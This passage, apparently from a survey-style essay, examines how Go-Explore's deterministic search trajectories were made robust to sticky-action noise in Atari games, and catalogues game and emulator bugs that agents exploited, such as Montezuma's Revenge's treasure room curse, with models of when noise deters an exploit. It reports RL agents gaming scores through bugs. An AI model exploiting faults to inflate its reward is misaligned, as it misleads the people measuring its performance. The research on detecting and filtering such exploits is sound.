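For these five runs, the Uber team excluded trajectories that used a bug in the treasure room, then took the best remaining trajectory from each of the 57 searches that had finished the first level. It divided 50 of them at random into five groups of ten and did not use the other seven. The resulting networks completed the first level in 99.8% of test episodes, and one of the five also completed the second level every time.

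More demonstrations could help because the network learns something from each, but they also raise the chance that at least one works. If each demonstration had an independent 40% chance of succeeding, at least one out of ten would succeed 99.4% of the time. Five successes out of five would therefore be likely even if the network learned nothing useful from the other nine. With four demonstrations, the figure would be 87%, and the team reported no failures with four either.

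The calculation shows why variety matters under noise. If one trajectory depends on a jump that sticky actions often spoil, the network can progress along another that avoids it. However, the calculation does not prove that the demonstrations worked separately, and training on ten demonstrations also divides the practice among them.

Learning to play reliably still took an average of 4.35 billion game frames without domain knowledge, or 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors. The search that found a solution had run for only 1.2 billion frames.

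### The Pitfall trajectories that failed

The search in Pitfall found trajectories worth about 70,000 points, but the Uber team could not turn the full-length trajectories into robust networks. The team made five attempts, each with a single demonstration from a different search, and the starting point never got close to the beginning of the game.

The team then cut the trajectories to at most half their length, from 20 minutes of play to about nine. It ended each one just after a reward, so that the agent had a reward to earn on its first attempts. Robustification worked with four of these shorter demonstrations per run.

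The main obstacle in Pitfall may have been its many near-identical rooms rather than sticky actions. In one demonstration, the character crosses a room from right to left and later crosses a nearly identical room, in a different part of the game, from left to right. A network whose only input is the screen needs a memory of where the character has been to choose the right direction.

The network had a form of memory but little chance to learn to use it, because the backward algorithm started each attempt from a saved state in the middle of the game, without the history of earlier rooms. The network could have used the on-screen score and clock to tell the two rooms apart, but in practice these do not seem to have been enough.

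The number of demonstrations may also have mattered. The failed attempts used one each, while the successful ones used four, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of variety. If single demonstrations worked 40% of the time, as in Montezuma's Revenge, five failures in a row would still happen about 8% of the time. The team thought several full-length demonstrations might have worked but did not have time to try.

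### The dispute over noise in training

On the day of the announcement, Alex Irpan criticised the results in a blog post. He noted that the Uber team had tested its networks only with a random start, while the best earlier method had been tested with sticky actions as well. He expected that repeating the robustification would easily fix this. He was more concerned that both phases depended on a simulator. The search needed a game that was deterministic or could return to any saved state, and the backward algorithm also started its attempts from saved states. An agent without these advantages has a much harder problem, so he questioned whether the team had solved the benchmark that other researchers were working on.

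The team replied on 3 December that it had followed the older convention of random no-ops and had not known that researchers were moving to sticky actions. It also argued that learning with a simulator is a different problem from learning without one. A robot might train in a simulation that its designers can make deterministic, so that only the finished robot has to cope with noise. Without a simulator, the agent has to cope with noise while it learns. The team proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases. It acknowledged that it had not tested Go-Explore with noise throughout training, where an earlier method, Random Network Distillation, still had the best result.

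The reply is a good defence of the method but narrows the original claim. Networks that score well under sticky actions have learned to withstand them, regardless of how the team found the demonstrations. But a score that depends on deterministic training is not directly comparable with the score of an agent that never had a deterministic game to search. The 2019 paper therefore limits all its claims to noise in testing.

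### Solutions that noise makes impossible

Irpan also doubted that training could always repair a solution found without noise. His example was an archery game with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other with a wide bullseye worth 50. Without wind, the best plan is to aim at the tiny bullseye. In a strong, unpredictable wind, the wide one is better, but robustification would start from demonstrations that all aim at the tiny one.

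Suppose that in the wind, the archer hits the tiny 100-point bullseye 10% of the time and the wide 50-point one 90% of the time. Aiming at the tiny bullseye then earns 10 points per shot on average, and aiming at the wide one earns 45. PPO would favour the wide bullseye if the agent discovered it. But the backward algorithm would count this better plan as a failure, because a 50-point shot never matches the demonstration's 100 points, and the starting point would stop moving.

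The Uber team described a similar weakness in the 2019 paper and called it the busy-highway problem. An agent has to cross a road, either by walking through the traffic or by taking a longer route over a bridge. In a deterministic game, the search eventually finds a sequence of steps that avoids every car. Because this route is shorter than the bridge, the agent walks through the traffic in all the chosen demonstrations, and no network can learn to do that reliably once the cars become unpredictable.

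The team suggested including more of the trajectories from the search, so that some would use the bridge. This is more important because the program stops slow attempts. If an agent starts from a demonstration of crossing on foot and takes the bridge instead, it may reach the reward more than 50 steps late, and the program would cut it off before it could learn that the bridge works.

Both examples are invented, and the team left open how common such problems are. But the examples show that ten demonstrations protect against a fragile solution only if they differ in the right way, since ten routes that all go through the traffic would be no better than one.

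### Results on eleven games

In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues later applied the method to more games, robustifying trajectories for 11 that had been hard to explore or on which earlier agents still scored below the human average. They used sticky actions in both robustification and testing. When they compared Go-Explore with the best previous scores, they excluded results obtained only with no-ops.

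The basic recipe was the same, with ten demonstrations and a 10% threshold. In their preprint, Ecoffet and colleagues also made the checks stricter by testing selected checkpoints for 100 episodes each, then retesting the best one for 1,000 new episodes. The table gives the results without domain knowledge.

| Game | Search in the deterministic game | After robustification, with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
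| Berzerk | 131,216 | 197,376 |
| Bowling | 247 | 260 |
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −4,242 | −3,660 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 |

In six of the 11 games, the networks scored clearly higher under noise than the search had scored without it, and in Freeway and Pitfall the scores were nearly the same. In the preprint, Ecoffet and colleagues give two reasons for the higher scores. The first is that reinforcement learning is better than the search at making small improvements. The second is that a network given ten demonstrations can follow the best of them, whereas the search's score is an average over many runs.

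Scores fell by 43% in Gravitar, 26% in Venture and 3% in Solaris. The falls in Gravitar and Venture are notable because the comparison otherwise favours the networks, which had the best of ten demonstrations to learn from. The scores alone don't show whether some of the lost points depended on sequences that sticky actions make hard to repeat, whether the networks needed more training, or whether noise simply makes these games harder.

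According to Ecoffet and colleagues, a demonstration remains useful only if a close approximation to it still earns a high score in the noisy game. Unlike the crossing through traffic, a route through Montezuma's Revenge usually meets this condition, because reaching a ladder a few frames late rarely matters.

With domain knowledge, the networks averaged 102,571 points in Pitfall, close to the maximum of 112,000, so the trouble with long trajectories in 2019 could be avoided even under noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, they averaged 1,731,645, and the main constraint on their scores seems to have been the usual limit of 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Without the limit, one network frequently scored more than 40 million.

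### A version trained under noise throughout

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version of Go-Explore that doesn't need a deterministic game or saved states. It still keeps an archive, but it returns to a cell by playing the game. A neural network receives the screen and a goal, and learns to reach that goal despite sticky actions.

Distant goals are hard to learn, so the program guides the network along the stored trajectory one cell at a time. The network receives a small reward for reaching the next cell or any of the nine after it, so it can miss part of the old route and still make progress. Once it reaches the end of the route, it either acts at random or uses what it has learned to head for new goals. By the end of training, the network had found about four times as many new cells with its learned behaviour as with random actions.

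This version used domain knowledge and averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. Both scores were above the human average and the best earlier results under sticky actions. They address much of Irpan's objection by showing that returning before exploring also works when the game is never deterministic.

Searching a deterministic game still produced far higher scores. With domain knowledge, the two-phase version earned about 18 times as many points as the version trained under noise in Montezuma's Revenge, and five times as many in Pitfall. These ratios are only a rough guide to the value of determinism, because the methods differed in other ways and the noise-trained version's scores were still rising when training ended. Its plots also show the average reward on the way to its best cell, which may not be the same measure as the score for a complete test episode.

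A search in a deterministic game can store a lucky sequence that no agent could repeat reliably, and the problem appears only when robustification fails. If the agent instead trains under noise from the start and has to play its way back to each cell, the problem appears much earlier, an advantage that the scores do not measure. In the preprint, Ecoffet and colleagues say that such sequences were not a major obstacle in their experiments but could prevent robustification in other settings.

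## Bugs that Go-Explore found, and who removed them

Go-Explore's search keeps whichever trajectory scores highest, however it earned the points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the version without domain knowledge usually got its best score from a bug. The Uber team discarded those trajectories before training any networks, so its experiments do not show whether noise would have removed the bug.

### The treasure room curse

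Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where gems are worth 1,000 points each. After a while, the game normally moves the player on to the next level. According to *Go-Explore*, a specific sequence of actions prevents this, so the player stays in the treasure room indefinitely and new gems keep appearing. The bug was already known as the "treasure room curse", and the team cites a list on the website Atari Compendium.

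In 51 of the 57 searches that finished the first level without domain knowledge, the highest-scoring trajectory used the bug.

The search's rules help explain why this happened so often. Every gem raises the score, so the search can keep replacing the trajectories stored for the same few treasure-room cells. Each replacement also resets some of the counts that the search uses to choose where to explore next, including how often it has chosen that cell. The search favours cells with low counts, so each new gem makes it more likely to return to the treasure room.

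The searches with domain knowledge averaged about 16,300 points per level, so 17 extra gems are worth more than a whole level.

### How the team filtered out the bug

The team chose demonstrations only from trajectories that had reached the highest level in their search's archive. This works because an agent that triggers the bug on level 1 can never leave the treasure room, so a trajectory that reaches level 2 cannot have triggered it on level 1.

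Suppose an archive holds one trajectory that scored 80,000 points in the first treasure room and another that scored 30,000 and reached level 2. The highest level in the archive is 2, so the team drops the first trajectory and uses the second.

The rule can miss the bug at the highest level. A trajectory could finish level 1 normally, trigger the bug in the treasure room of level 2 and still pass the filter. This was probably rare, since only one of the 100 searches without domain knowledge finished level 2.

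The filter also relied on the level number, which the search did not have. The team counts this as domain knowledge, which this version of Go-Explore was supposed to do without. The networks still learned to play from the screen alone, but people who knew about the bug had chosen the demonstrations.

The searches with domain knowledge did not need a filter, because none of their highest-scoring trajectories used the bug. The program preferred to explore from cells in the highest level it had reached, so it spent less time in earlier treasure rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues give the formula for the 2021 version, which multiplies a cell's weight by

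0.1^(L − l),

where L is the highest level in the archive and l is the level of the cell. Once the search reaches level 3, a cell in the first treasure room has only a hundredth of the weight it would otherwise have. The best scores in the 2019 paper came from trajectories that finished many levels.

The team also ended the demonstrations from these searches after level 3. A player has to leave three treasure rooms to get that far, so these demonstrations could not contain the bug.

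In both versions, the team removed the exploit before turning on sticky actions, by filtering the trajectories in one and steering the search towards new levels in the other.

### Whether noise would have removed it

There appears to be no published test of the treasure room bug under noise. The main text and methods of the 2021 paper do not mention one.

The result of such a test would depend on how many exactly timed button presses the bug needs. Robustification trains a network under noise to match the demonstrations, and moves the starting point back once 10% of attempts succeed. If the bug needs k presses to take effect on exactly the right frames, an otherwise perfect network will trigger it with probability 0.75ᵏ at the usual stickiness. That is just over 10% for eight presses and 7.5% for nine. As a rough estimate, training could therefore get past a trigger that needs up to eight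 exact presses, but would probably stall on a longer one.

The number of exact presses the bug requires is unknown, but the bug could survive sticky actions. Once the agent has triggered it, collecting gems should not require precise timing. A failed attempt may also do little harm, because the game would move the player to the next level as usual.

The networks trained on filtered demonstrations could have found the bug themselves, since the demonstrations passed through the first treasure room. But they completed level 1 in 99.8% of test episodes, so they almost never used the bug in that room.

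This is weak evidence that noise discourages the bug, because training offered little reward for finding it. Endless gems are valuable only if the agent has time to collect them, and attempts ended soon after the demonstration did. In Ecoffet and colleagues' 2021 settings, a successful attempt continued for a random number of extra steps. If each step was one decision, half of these extensions lasted about two seconds or less, and the longest lasted about 73 seconds.

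The filter also makes it harder to compare scores before and after robustification. In 2019, the searches without domain knowledge averaged 57,439 points and the trained networks averaged 43,763, which is 24% lower. Noise may not explain the whole drop, because the search average apparently includes points from the bug, while the networks learned from demonstrations without it.

In the 2021 paper, the networks instead outscored the search, by 43,791 points to 24,758. This may be because the later search counted a score only when the episode ended, so a trajectory that was still collecting gems would not count unless it continued until the time limit. The two searches also differed in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

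### Two more bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

Trained networks have exploited a bug in this game. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) describes agents trained with the help of recorded expert play. In some test episodes, the agents used an "unreported bug" to score over 100,000 points, with a maximum of 804,900. The researchers left those episodes out of the average.

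It is unclear whether this was the treasure room curse, though an endless supply of 1,000-point gems would explain such a high score, since the agent would need only about 800. It is also unclear whether the game had sticky actions. The scores varied between episodes, so there must have been some randomness, but it may have come from the agent's own choices. The result shows that a trained network can exploit a bug in this game, but not how well the exploit withstands noise.

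*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a search method for games with rare rewards, reports a different bug. It occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If the agent is carrying a key when it jumps left from the rope on the right and hits the skull's platform, it loses the key and gains points.

The agent can repeat this because the key in the first room reappears after a delay, as Salimans and Chen had noticed. The agent fetches the key, returns to the middle room, collects the reward and waits for the next key. Like the treasure room curse, this loop can keep the agent on the same level indefinitely.

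The researchers again removed the exploit by hand. Whenever the agent earned points, their program checked the last four frames in the part of the screen where the agent jumps from the rope. This check works only for a bug that someone has already noticed, and only in that part of the room.

From the description of the bug, the agent seems to need a key and a jump that touches the platform, which may not require exact timing. But the researchers say nobody had documented the bug before, so the right jump may be harder to make than it looks, or players may rarely have had a reason to try it.

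### The score that falls to zero at one million

Some bugs lower the agent's recorded score. The ALE calculates the reward from the change in the game's score, and some games have a six-digit counter that returns to zero after 999,999. If an agent with 999,500 points collects a jewel worth 1,000, the counter shows 500 and the ALE gives a reward of −999,000. Each rollover puts the recorded total another million points below the true score.

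Ecoffet and colleagues patched this fault to compare their agents fairly with the human record of 1.2 million in Montezuma's Revenge. Without the patch, an episode that scored 1,731,645, their best average, would have counted as 731,645, less than an episode that earned 900,000.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found the same problem in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. Its agent's recorded score in Asterix climbed to a million and then jumped between zero and a million, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. Published scores for two earlier agents, Rainbow and Ape-X, show the same pattern. According to the paper, the fault can make a weaker agent appear better than a stronger one.

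It also seems to have limited Go-Explore's search in other games. In the full table of scores from 2021, the search scores for eight games, including Asterix, Video Pinball and Q\*bert, are between 996,220 and 999,999. A search that keeps the highest recorded score would stop there, because a few more points would return the score to nearly zero. The Q\*bert score of 999,975 could have come from the bug that makes the platforms blink, but the total doesn't show how the search reached it. Ecoffet and colleagues did not robustify the Q\*bert trajectories.

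The effect on learning depends on whether the agent limits the size of each reward during training, as many do. The version of Go-Explore that trained under noise throughout limited game rewards to between −2 and 2, so a loss of 999,000 points would count as a loss of 2. An agent that receives the full penalty could learn to stop scoring just below a million.

Sticky actions don't prevent this fault, because the counter rolls over whenever the score passes 999,999, even if the agent's button presses are delayed.

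### Losing lives on purpose

Ecoffet and colleagues also found a bug in the ALE that prevents an agent from making progress in Montezuma's Revenge on its last life. The bug affected the version of Go-Explore that trained under noise throughout. Its network had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, so it reached its last life sooner and then got stuck.

They avoided the bug by ending each episode at the first death, for this version and this game only. This also made sacrificing a life useless, since the agent could no longer continue afterwards.

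The network probably learned this behaviour with sticky actions turned on. Ecoffet and colleagues list sticky actions as active in their table of Atari settings, and they write in the published paper that this version explored directly in an environment with built-in randomness. But the network must have learned to sacrifice lives before the researchers changed the rule, and those earlier runs may have used different settings.

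If the settings were the same, the agent learned this shortcut under noise. This is unsurprising because dying rarely requires precision. An agent that plans to run into a monster can arrive a frame or two late and still die.

The behaviour contradicts an assumption in *Go-Explore*, which in 2019 described losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge as "a strict waste of time" because the player returns to the place where he entered the room. But losing a life can also change the rest of the room, for example by removing the monster that killed the player and was blocking his way.

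The 2019 search could not have found this, because it also ended episodes at the first death. The team used that rule because its program detected a change of room from a sudden jump in the player's position, and could wrongly register a return to the entrance after a death as a move into another room.

In Pitfall, dying can also help the player cross a room. After losing a life, the player reappears at a fixed place on the left of the screen, so a player who enters from the right and dies soon afterwards skips the hazards in the middle. The Uber team described this as "a form of teleportation" and let episodes continue after a death so that the search could use it.

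The team does not say how often the search used the trick. The search favours shorter trajectories, so it would favour the trick when it saved time. But the trick helps only when the player travels from right to left, and he has a limited number of lives.

The exploit should work well under noise, because the player can die at any point soon after entering the room and a late button press does not change where he reappears. Sticky actions might even cause the death by accident.

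### Bugs, permitted tactics and unclear cases

A tactic can look like cheating without relying on a bug. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) uses the term "score exploit" for behaviour that maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It classifies eight games, including Seaquest and Kung-Fu Master, as ones where simple random exploration finds such a strategy.

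The treasure room curse is both a score exploit and a bug exploit, because the agent stops progressing and relies on a fault in the game. Teleporting in Pitfall is neither, because the agent sacrifices a life, as the rules allow, and uses the time it saves to look for more treasure.

| Behaviour or fault | Type | Needs exact timing? | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the treasure room | Bug in the game | Unknown for the trigger, probably not afterwards | Filtered the trajectories or steered the search |
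| Trading keys for points in the middle room | Bug, using a key whose return may be intentional | Unknown, possibly not | Added a check of the screen |
| Score rolling over at one million | Fault in how the ALE calculates reward | No | Patched it for Montezuma's Revenge |
| Getting stuck on the last life | Fault in the ALE | Apparently not | Ended episodes at the first death |
| Sacrificing lives in Montezuma's Revenge | Probably a permitted tactic | Probably not | Ended episodes at the first death |
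| Teleporting by dying in Pitfall | Permitted tactic | No | Allowed it |

Sacrificing lives is harder to classify than teleporting because it is less clear why it helps. It is legitimate play if the game was designed to remove or move a hazard after a death, but a bug exploit if the hazard disappears because of a programming mistake. The agent earns the same reward in either case, so training under noise would reinforce the behaviour equally.

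## When noise removes an exploit and when it selects a more reliable one

Sticky actions change how often a behaviour works, and therefore how much reward it earns on average, but an agent still favours whatever earns the most. A simple model shows when this change is enough to make an agent give up an exploit.

### What an exploit has to earn

Suppose an exploit works with probability p under noise. It earns H points when it works and L points when it fails, while ordinary play earns S. An agent that maximises its average score prefers the exploit when

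p × H + (1 − p) × L > S.

If success pays more than failure, this is the same as

p > (S − L) / (H − L).

For example, an exploit that earns 10,000 points when it works and nothing when it fails beats ordinary play worth 1,000 points if it works more than 10% of the time. The Q\*bert bug earned so many points that it needed to work in only about 1.5% of episodes to beat ordinary play.

The success rate an exploit needs also depends on how much a failed attempt loses. If ordinary play earns 9,000 points and a failed attempt ends the game with no points, the same 10,000-point exploit must work more than 90% of the time to be worth trying. If a failed attempt loses nothing, L equals S, and the exploit is worth trying at any success rate above zero. The treasure room bug in Montezuma's Revenge may be close to this case, since a player who fails to trigger it moves on to the next level.

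The points in this condition are the rewards the agent trains on, which can differ from the game score. Many agents limit the size of each reward, and Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this overemphasises small rewards. A fault that gives 100,000 points at once may then count for no more than an ordinary reward, while a fault that gives 100 points a thousand times keeps much more of its value. Ecoffet and colleagues instead scaled the rewards in each game to a suitable range, using information about them from the search.

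An agent may also never learn an exploit that satisfies the condition. An agent that trains under noise must first succeed by chance, which may never happen if the exploit works once in a million attempts. Go-Explore avoids this problem by giving the network a recording of the exploit to learn from. But because of its 10% threshold for moving the starting point back, training could still stall on an exploit that would be worthwhile at a success rate of 2%.

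### How late the presses can be

The success rate depends on how many button presses the exploit needs and how late each one can be. With a stickiness of ς, a press takes effect more than w frames late only if the draws favour repetition w + 1 times in a row, which has a probability of ς^(w+1). If all m presses must take effect no more than w frames late, then

p = (1 − ς^(w+1))^m.

The table gives the results at the usual stickiness of 0.25. The last column uses the 450 presses of the earlier five-minute example.

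| Delay that each press can tolerate | 10 presses | 50 presses | 450 presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6 in 10 million | Less than 1 in 10⁵⁶ |
| 1 frame | 52% | 4% | 2 in 10 trillion |
| 2 frames | 85% | 46% | 0.08% |
| 3 frames | 96% | 82% | 17% |

An exploit with 50 presses almost certainly fails with no leeway in timing, but with three frames (a twentieth of a second) of leeway it succeeds in four attempts out of five.

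The formula assumes that a late press never makes the next one harder, that the agent cannot correct a mistake or try again, and that it holds each new action long enough for a late press to take effect. The formula is often too optimistic for a memorised list, because small errors in position build up over a game, but it can be too pessimistic for an agent that watches the screen.

Training under noise can raise the success rate without changing the exploit. Suppose each of the 50 presses works on any of four consecutive frames. In the deterministic game, all four frames work equally well. If a search picks among them at random, some presses will fall on the last frame, where any delay makes the press fail, and the whole sequence will succeed under noise only about 1.3% of the time. An agent that learns to press on the first of the four frames will succeed 82% of the time. It uses the same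 fault and earns the same points, but more reliably. An agent with a frame skip of 4 cannot adjust its timing this finely, but it may be able to make the same improvement by changing its position.

Combining the two formulas shows how many presses an exploit can need and still be worthwhile. The next table assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing.

| Payoff compared with ordinary play | Most presses, no delay allowed | Most presses, up to 1 frame late | Most presses, up to 3 frames late |
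|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 10 | 177 |
| 10 times | 8 | 35 | 588 |
| 100 times | 16 | 71 | 1,176 |

An exploit can require another eight exactly timed presses for each tenfold increase in its payoff and still be worth attempting. Noise can therefore easily make an exploit that needs ten exact presses not worth attempting if it doubles the score, but not if it multiplies the score by a hundred.

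### Correcting a late press

An agent that watches the screen may notice that a press came too late and repeat it. If it can make r attempts at each exact press without a penalty, the chance that all of them fail is 0.25ʳ. The chance of completing the exploit is then

p = (1 − 0.25ʳ)^m.

This is the earlier formula with r in place of w + 1, so one more attempt helps exactly as much as one more frame of tolerance. An agent with only one attempt at each of fifty exact presses almost never completes the sequence, but with up to four attempts at each, it does so 82% of the time.

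*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a correction in a maze game. An agent trained without sticky actions tried to move right, but the game repeated its previous action and moved it up. The agent moved back down and tried to go right again, but the game repeated the downward move, so the agent had to correct its course again. It needed about 46 steps instead of 32 to finish the maze, but it still collected every reward and lost only a few hundredths of a point for bumping into walls.

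An agent may also be able to retry the whole exploit. If a sequence works 4% of the time and failure is harmless, 50 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. One success may be enough if the fault keeps giving reward once triggered.

In these formulas, noise penalises behaviour that needs precision and cannot recover from a delay, whether or not it exploits a bug. The Brute's long action lists have both weaknesses, although many of their points come from playing the game as its designers intended. An agent that collects a reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge has neither weakness, even if a bug makes the key come back.

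### The busy-highway problem

Noise is best justified when a solution works only because a deterministic game lets the agent repeat it. In the busy-highway problem from *Go-Explore*, a deterministic search selects such a solution, the short walk through the traffic, instead of the longer route over a bridge.

Suppose reaching the other side is worth 100 points, and the agent values a reward 0.1% less for each decision it has to wait. If the bridge takes 100 decisions longer, its reward is worth about 90 points. In the deterministic game, the agent prefers to walk through the traffic and earn 100. If the cars become unpredictable and only 20% of crossings on foot succeed, that route is worth 20 points and the bridge is much better. An agent that trains under these conditions from the start will learn to use the bridge if it finds it.

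In this example, noise removes an unreliable solution and favours a good one. Go-Explore loses this benefit if the agent crosses on foot in all its demonstrations. The Uber team proposed adding more trajectories from the search, but warned that if too many were impossible to repeat, learning from them might be less efficient than learning from scratch. It expected versions of Go-Explore trained with noise throughout to avoid the problem, because they could not reliably cross on foot.

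Sticky actions delay the agent's movements, but the cars may still follow the same pattern, so traffic can remain predictable. In games that use the player's actions to generate random numbers, a late press can also change what happens next. In other games, the agent may be able to see a gap in the traffic and adjust to a short delay.

Such a crossing can survive robustification, since Ecoffet and colleagues' networks reached the maximum score in Freeway with sticky actions. Freeway is more forgiving than the imagined highway because a collision only pushes the player back. It also has no bridge that would make crossing directly a mistake. The busy-highway problem arises only when the agent cannot predict or avoid the traffic and being hit carries a heavy penalty.

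Crossing on foot also involves no bug in the game. The example is therefore a strong argument for using noise against replay exploits, but it provides little evidence about bugs.

### When noise makes a bug more attractive

Noise penalises precise play even when the game's designers meant to require it. *Gotta Learn Fast*, which uses three Sonic the Hedgehog games to test learning agents, describes a swing from which the player must jump at exactly the right time to reach a high platform. If "exactly" meant a single frame, sticky actions would spoil a quarter of well-timed jumps. The swing is a legitimate obstacle, but noise affects it just as it affects a bug that needs one exact press.

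This can make an agent switch from legitimate play to a bug. Suppose a legitimate route needs five exactly timed jumps and earns 1,000 points, while a bug also needs five presses, each of which can be up to three frames late, and earns 400. Failed attempts at either earn nothing. Without noise, the agent takes the legitimate route. With sticky actions, the legitimate route succeeds 24% of the time and earns 237 points on average. The bug succeeds 98% of the time and earns 392 on average, so the agent does better by using it.

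No published Atari experiment seems to have documented such a switch, but the example shows why a score that holds up under noise is not evidence that an agent plays as intended.

Noise can also interfere with learning in ways unrelated to timing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that its agent's mean score across Atari games fell slightly when the researchers used sticky actions in training and testing. They attribute this to a part of the agent that learns by predicting which action it took. With sticky actions, the game may carry out a different action from the one the agent chose, so some of the training labels are wrong. The common practice of giving the agent several recent frames at once worsens this problem, because the action can change partway through the group.

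The agent still beat the human baseline, and the researchers say it does not exploit the determinism of the original games. The result is evidence that the agent does not rely on exact replay. But it could still be using faults in the games that it can exploit even when a press comes a few frames late, because those would still work under noise.

### A replayed list that tolerated noise

Noise does not defeat every agent that ignores the screen. The Brute scored little better than random play with sticky actions, but *Gotta Learn Fast* describes an agent that withstands noise, JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), which uses no neural network and chooses its actions without looking at the game.

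It explores by running right for 100 decisions at a time, with occasional jumps. If its reward stops increasing, it runs left for 70 decisions, jumping periodically, and then runs right again. At the end of the episode, it saves the list of actions up to the point where its total reward was highest. In other episodes, it replays the best list it has saved. It does this at least a quarter of the time at first and more often as training continues, until it only replays in the last quarter of training.

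Because the game is noisy, JERK keeps an average score for each list of actions and updates it after every replay. Suppose one list earns 5,000 points the first time and only 1,000 in each replay, while another earns 2,500 every time. The first list leads at first, but after two replays its average has fallen to 2,333, and JERK switches to the second. The noise has made JERK choose a more reliable list, but JERK still doesn't use what is on the screen to choose its actions.

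*Gotta Learn Fast* tested JERK and several learning agents on 11 Sonic levels. Each agent had a million decisions per level, or about 18.5 hours of play. The scores average all the episodes in that period, so they include early failures and exploration. An agent earns 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 |
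| JERK | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 |
| PPO, after practice on other levels | 3,128 |
| People | 7,438 |

JERK beat PPO on seven of the 11 levels and Rainbow on four. In the first act of Hydrocity Zone, it scored 2,613 points, compared with 886 for Rainbow and 623 for PPO. The researchers suggest that JERK did better than PPO because it has perfect memory and an exploration strategy designed for the game. Running right is a good start in Sonic because the agent earns reward for moving that way.

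The noise was also milder than the ALE's sticky actions. Under the paper's "sticky frame skip", each action has a 25% chance of starting one frame late and never starts later than that, so a press that tolerates one frame of delay always works. With sticky actions, delays can be longer, and a sequence of 50 such presses would succeed only 4% of the time.

Sonic's rewards also made replay easier, because a player who mistimes a jump and fails halfway through a level keeps the points for the distance covered. JERK's success shows that some memorised lists of actions can work under some kinds of noise, and that an agent can find them by averaging its results, but similar lists may not work in an Atari game with sticky actions and fatal falls.

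### Networks that memorise whole mazes

Neural networks can memorise in a way that noise is even less likely to expose. Zhang and colleagues studied this in a simple maze game where they could control exactly what each agent saw in training. Each maze had two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 each, and a key that added 0.1 and ended the episode, so the best possible score was 2.1. An agent that took more than 200 steps lost a point.

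The researchers trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones. In some experiments, they reversed the value of each object in the training mazes with a probability of 50%. An object's appearance then gave no clue to its value, so the agent could only remember which objects were valuable in each maze. The table gives the average scores of the best three agents with image-processing networks in the simplest type of maze.

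| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every group earned the maximum in training, but agents trained on only 10 mazes failed in new ones. Agents could also memorise 1,000 mazes almost perfectly when the rewards were random.

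Zhang and colleagues then tested whether noise would prevent this memorising by training agents with sticky actions, with random starting positions, and with both. Random starts improved the scores on new mazes a little, but the agents could still learn random rewards almost perfectly in the simplest mazes. In mazes with obstacles, using both made it harder to memorise many random mazes but did not solve the problem.

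They also tested whether they could detect memorising by adding noise after training. In the simplest mazes, agents that did badly in new mazes still scored well in their training mazes, even with sticky actions, random starts or both. The agent that corrected its course after a repeated action was one of these agents. It had trained on only 10 mazes, and in a new one it got stuck near its starting position until time ran out.

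Random starts sometimes exposed failures that sticky actions did not. When the same agent started in a different part of a maze it had learned, it got stuck in a corner and earned no reward. An agent that had memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards coped with both kinds of noise because it had learned how to move around a maze as well as which objects to collect in each one.

Unlike the Brute, these agents respond to the screen. Zhang and colleagues describe what the agents learned as a "soft" lookup table, in which similar pictures lead to similar actions. A repeated action usually moves the agent to a square that it has already learned how to leave. The agent has memorised its training mazes, but it does not depend on an exact sequence of button presses.

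The main experiments used a weaker form of sticky actions than the ALE does. When an action stuck, the game repeated the action the agent had chosen on the previous step, rather than the one the game had carried out, so a new action could be at most one step late. Zhang and colleagues also tried the ALE's rule in the simplest mazes at several levels of stickiness. At very high levels, every agent failed because the character hardly ever moved. The test did not distinguish agents trained on 10 mazes from those trained on 10,000 at any level of stickiness.

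Under noise, the score from a single episode can be misleading. In one maze, a repeated action pushed a well-trained agent into an object that subtracted a point, so it scored about 1.1, while the agent that had memorised 10 mazes scored almost the full 2.1. The researchers chose these two episodes as illustrations and expected such bad luck to affect all agents about equally, so the reversal would probably disappear over many episodes.

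Mazes also leave more room for error than most Atari games. The objects do not move, extra steps are not penalised, and the agent has 200 steps for a task that takes about 30. In terms of the model, the agent can tolerate long delays and make many corrections. Salimans and Chen's agent in Montezuma's Revenge had much less room for error, and sticky actions reduced its score by 87%. The maze experiments therefore show that an agent can memorise and still pass a noise test, but not how often this happens in Atari games.

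### A Pong agent that watches its opponent

Agents can also learn shortcuts that don't depend on a memorised sequence or a fault in the game. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) describes agents that learned to use the opponent's paddle in this way to return the ball.

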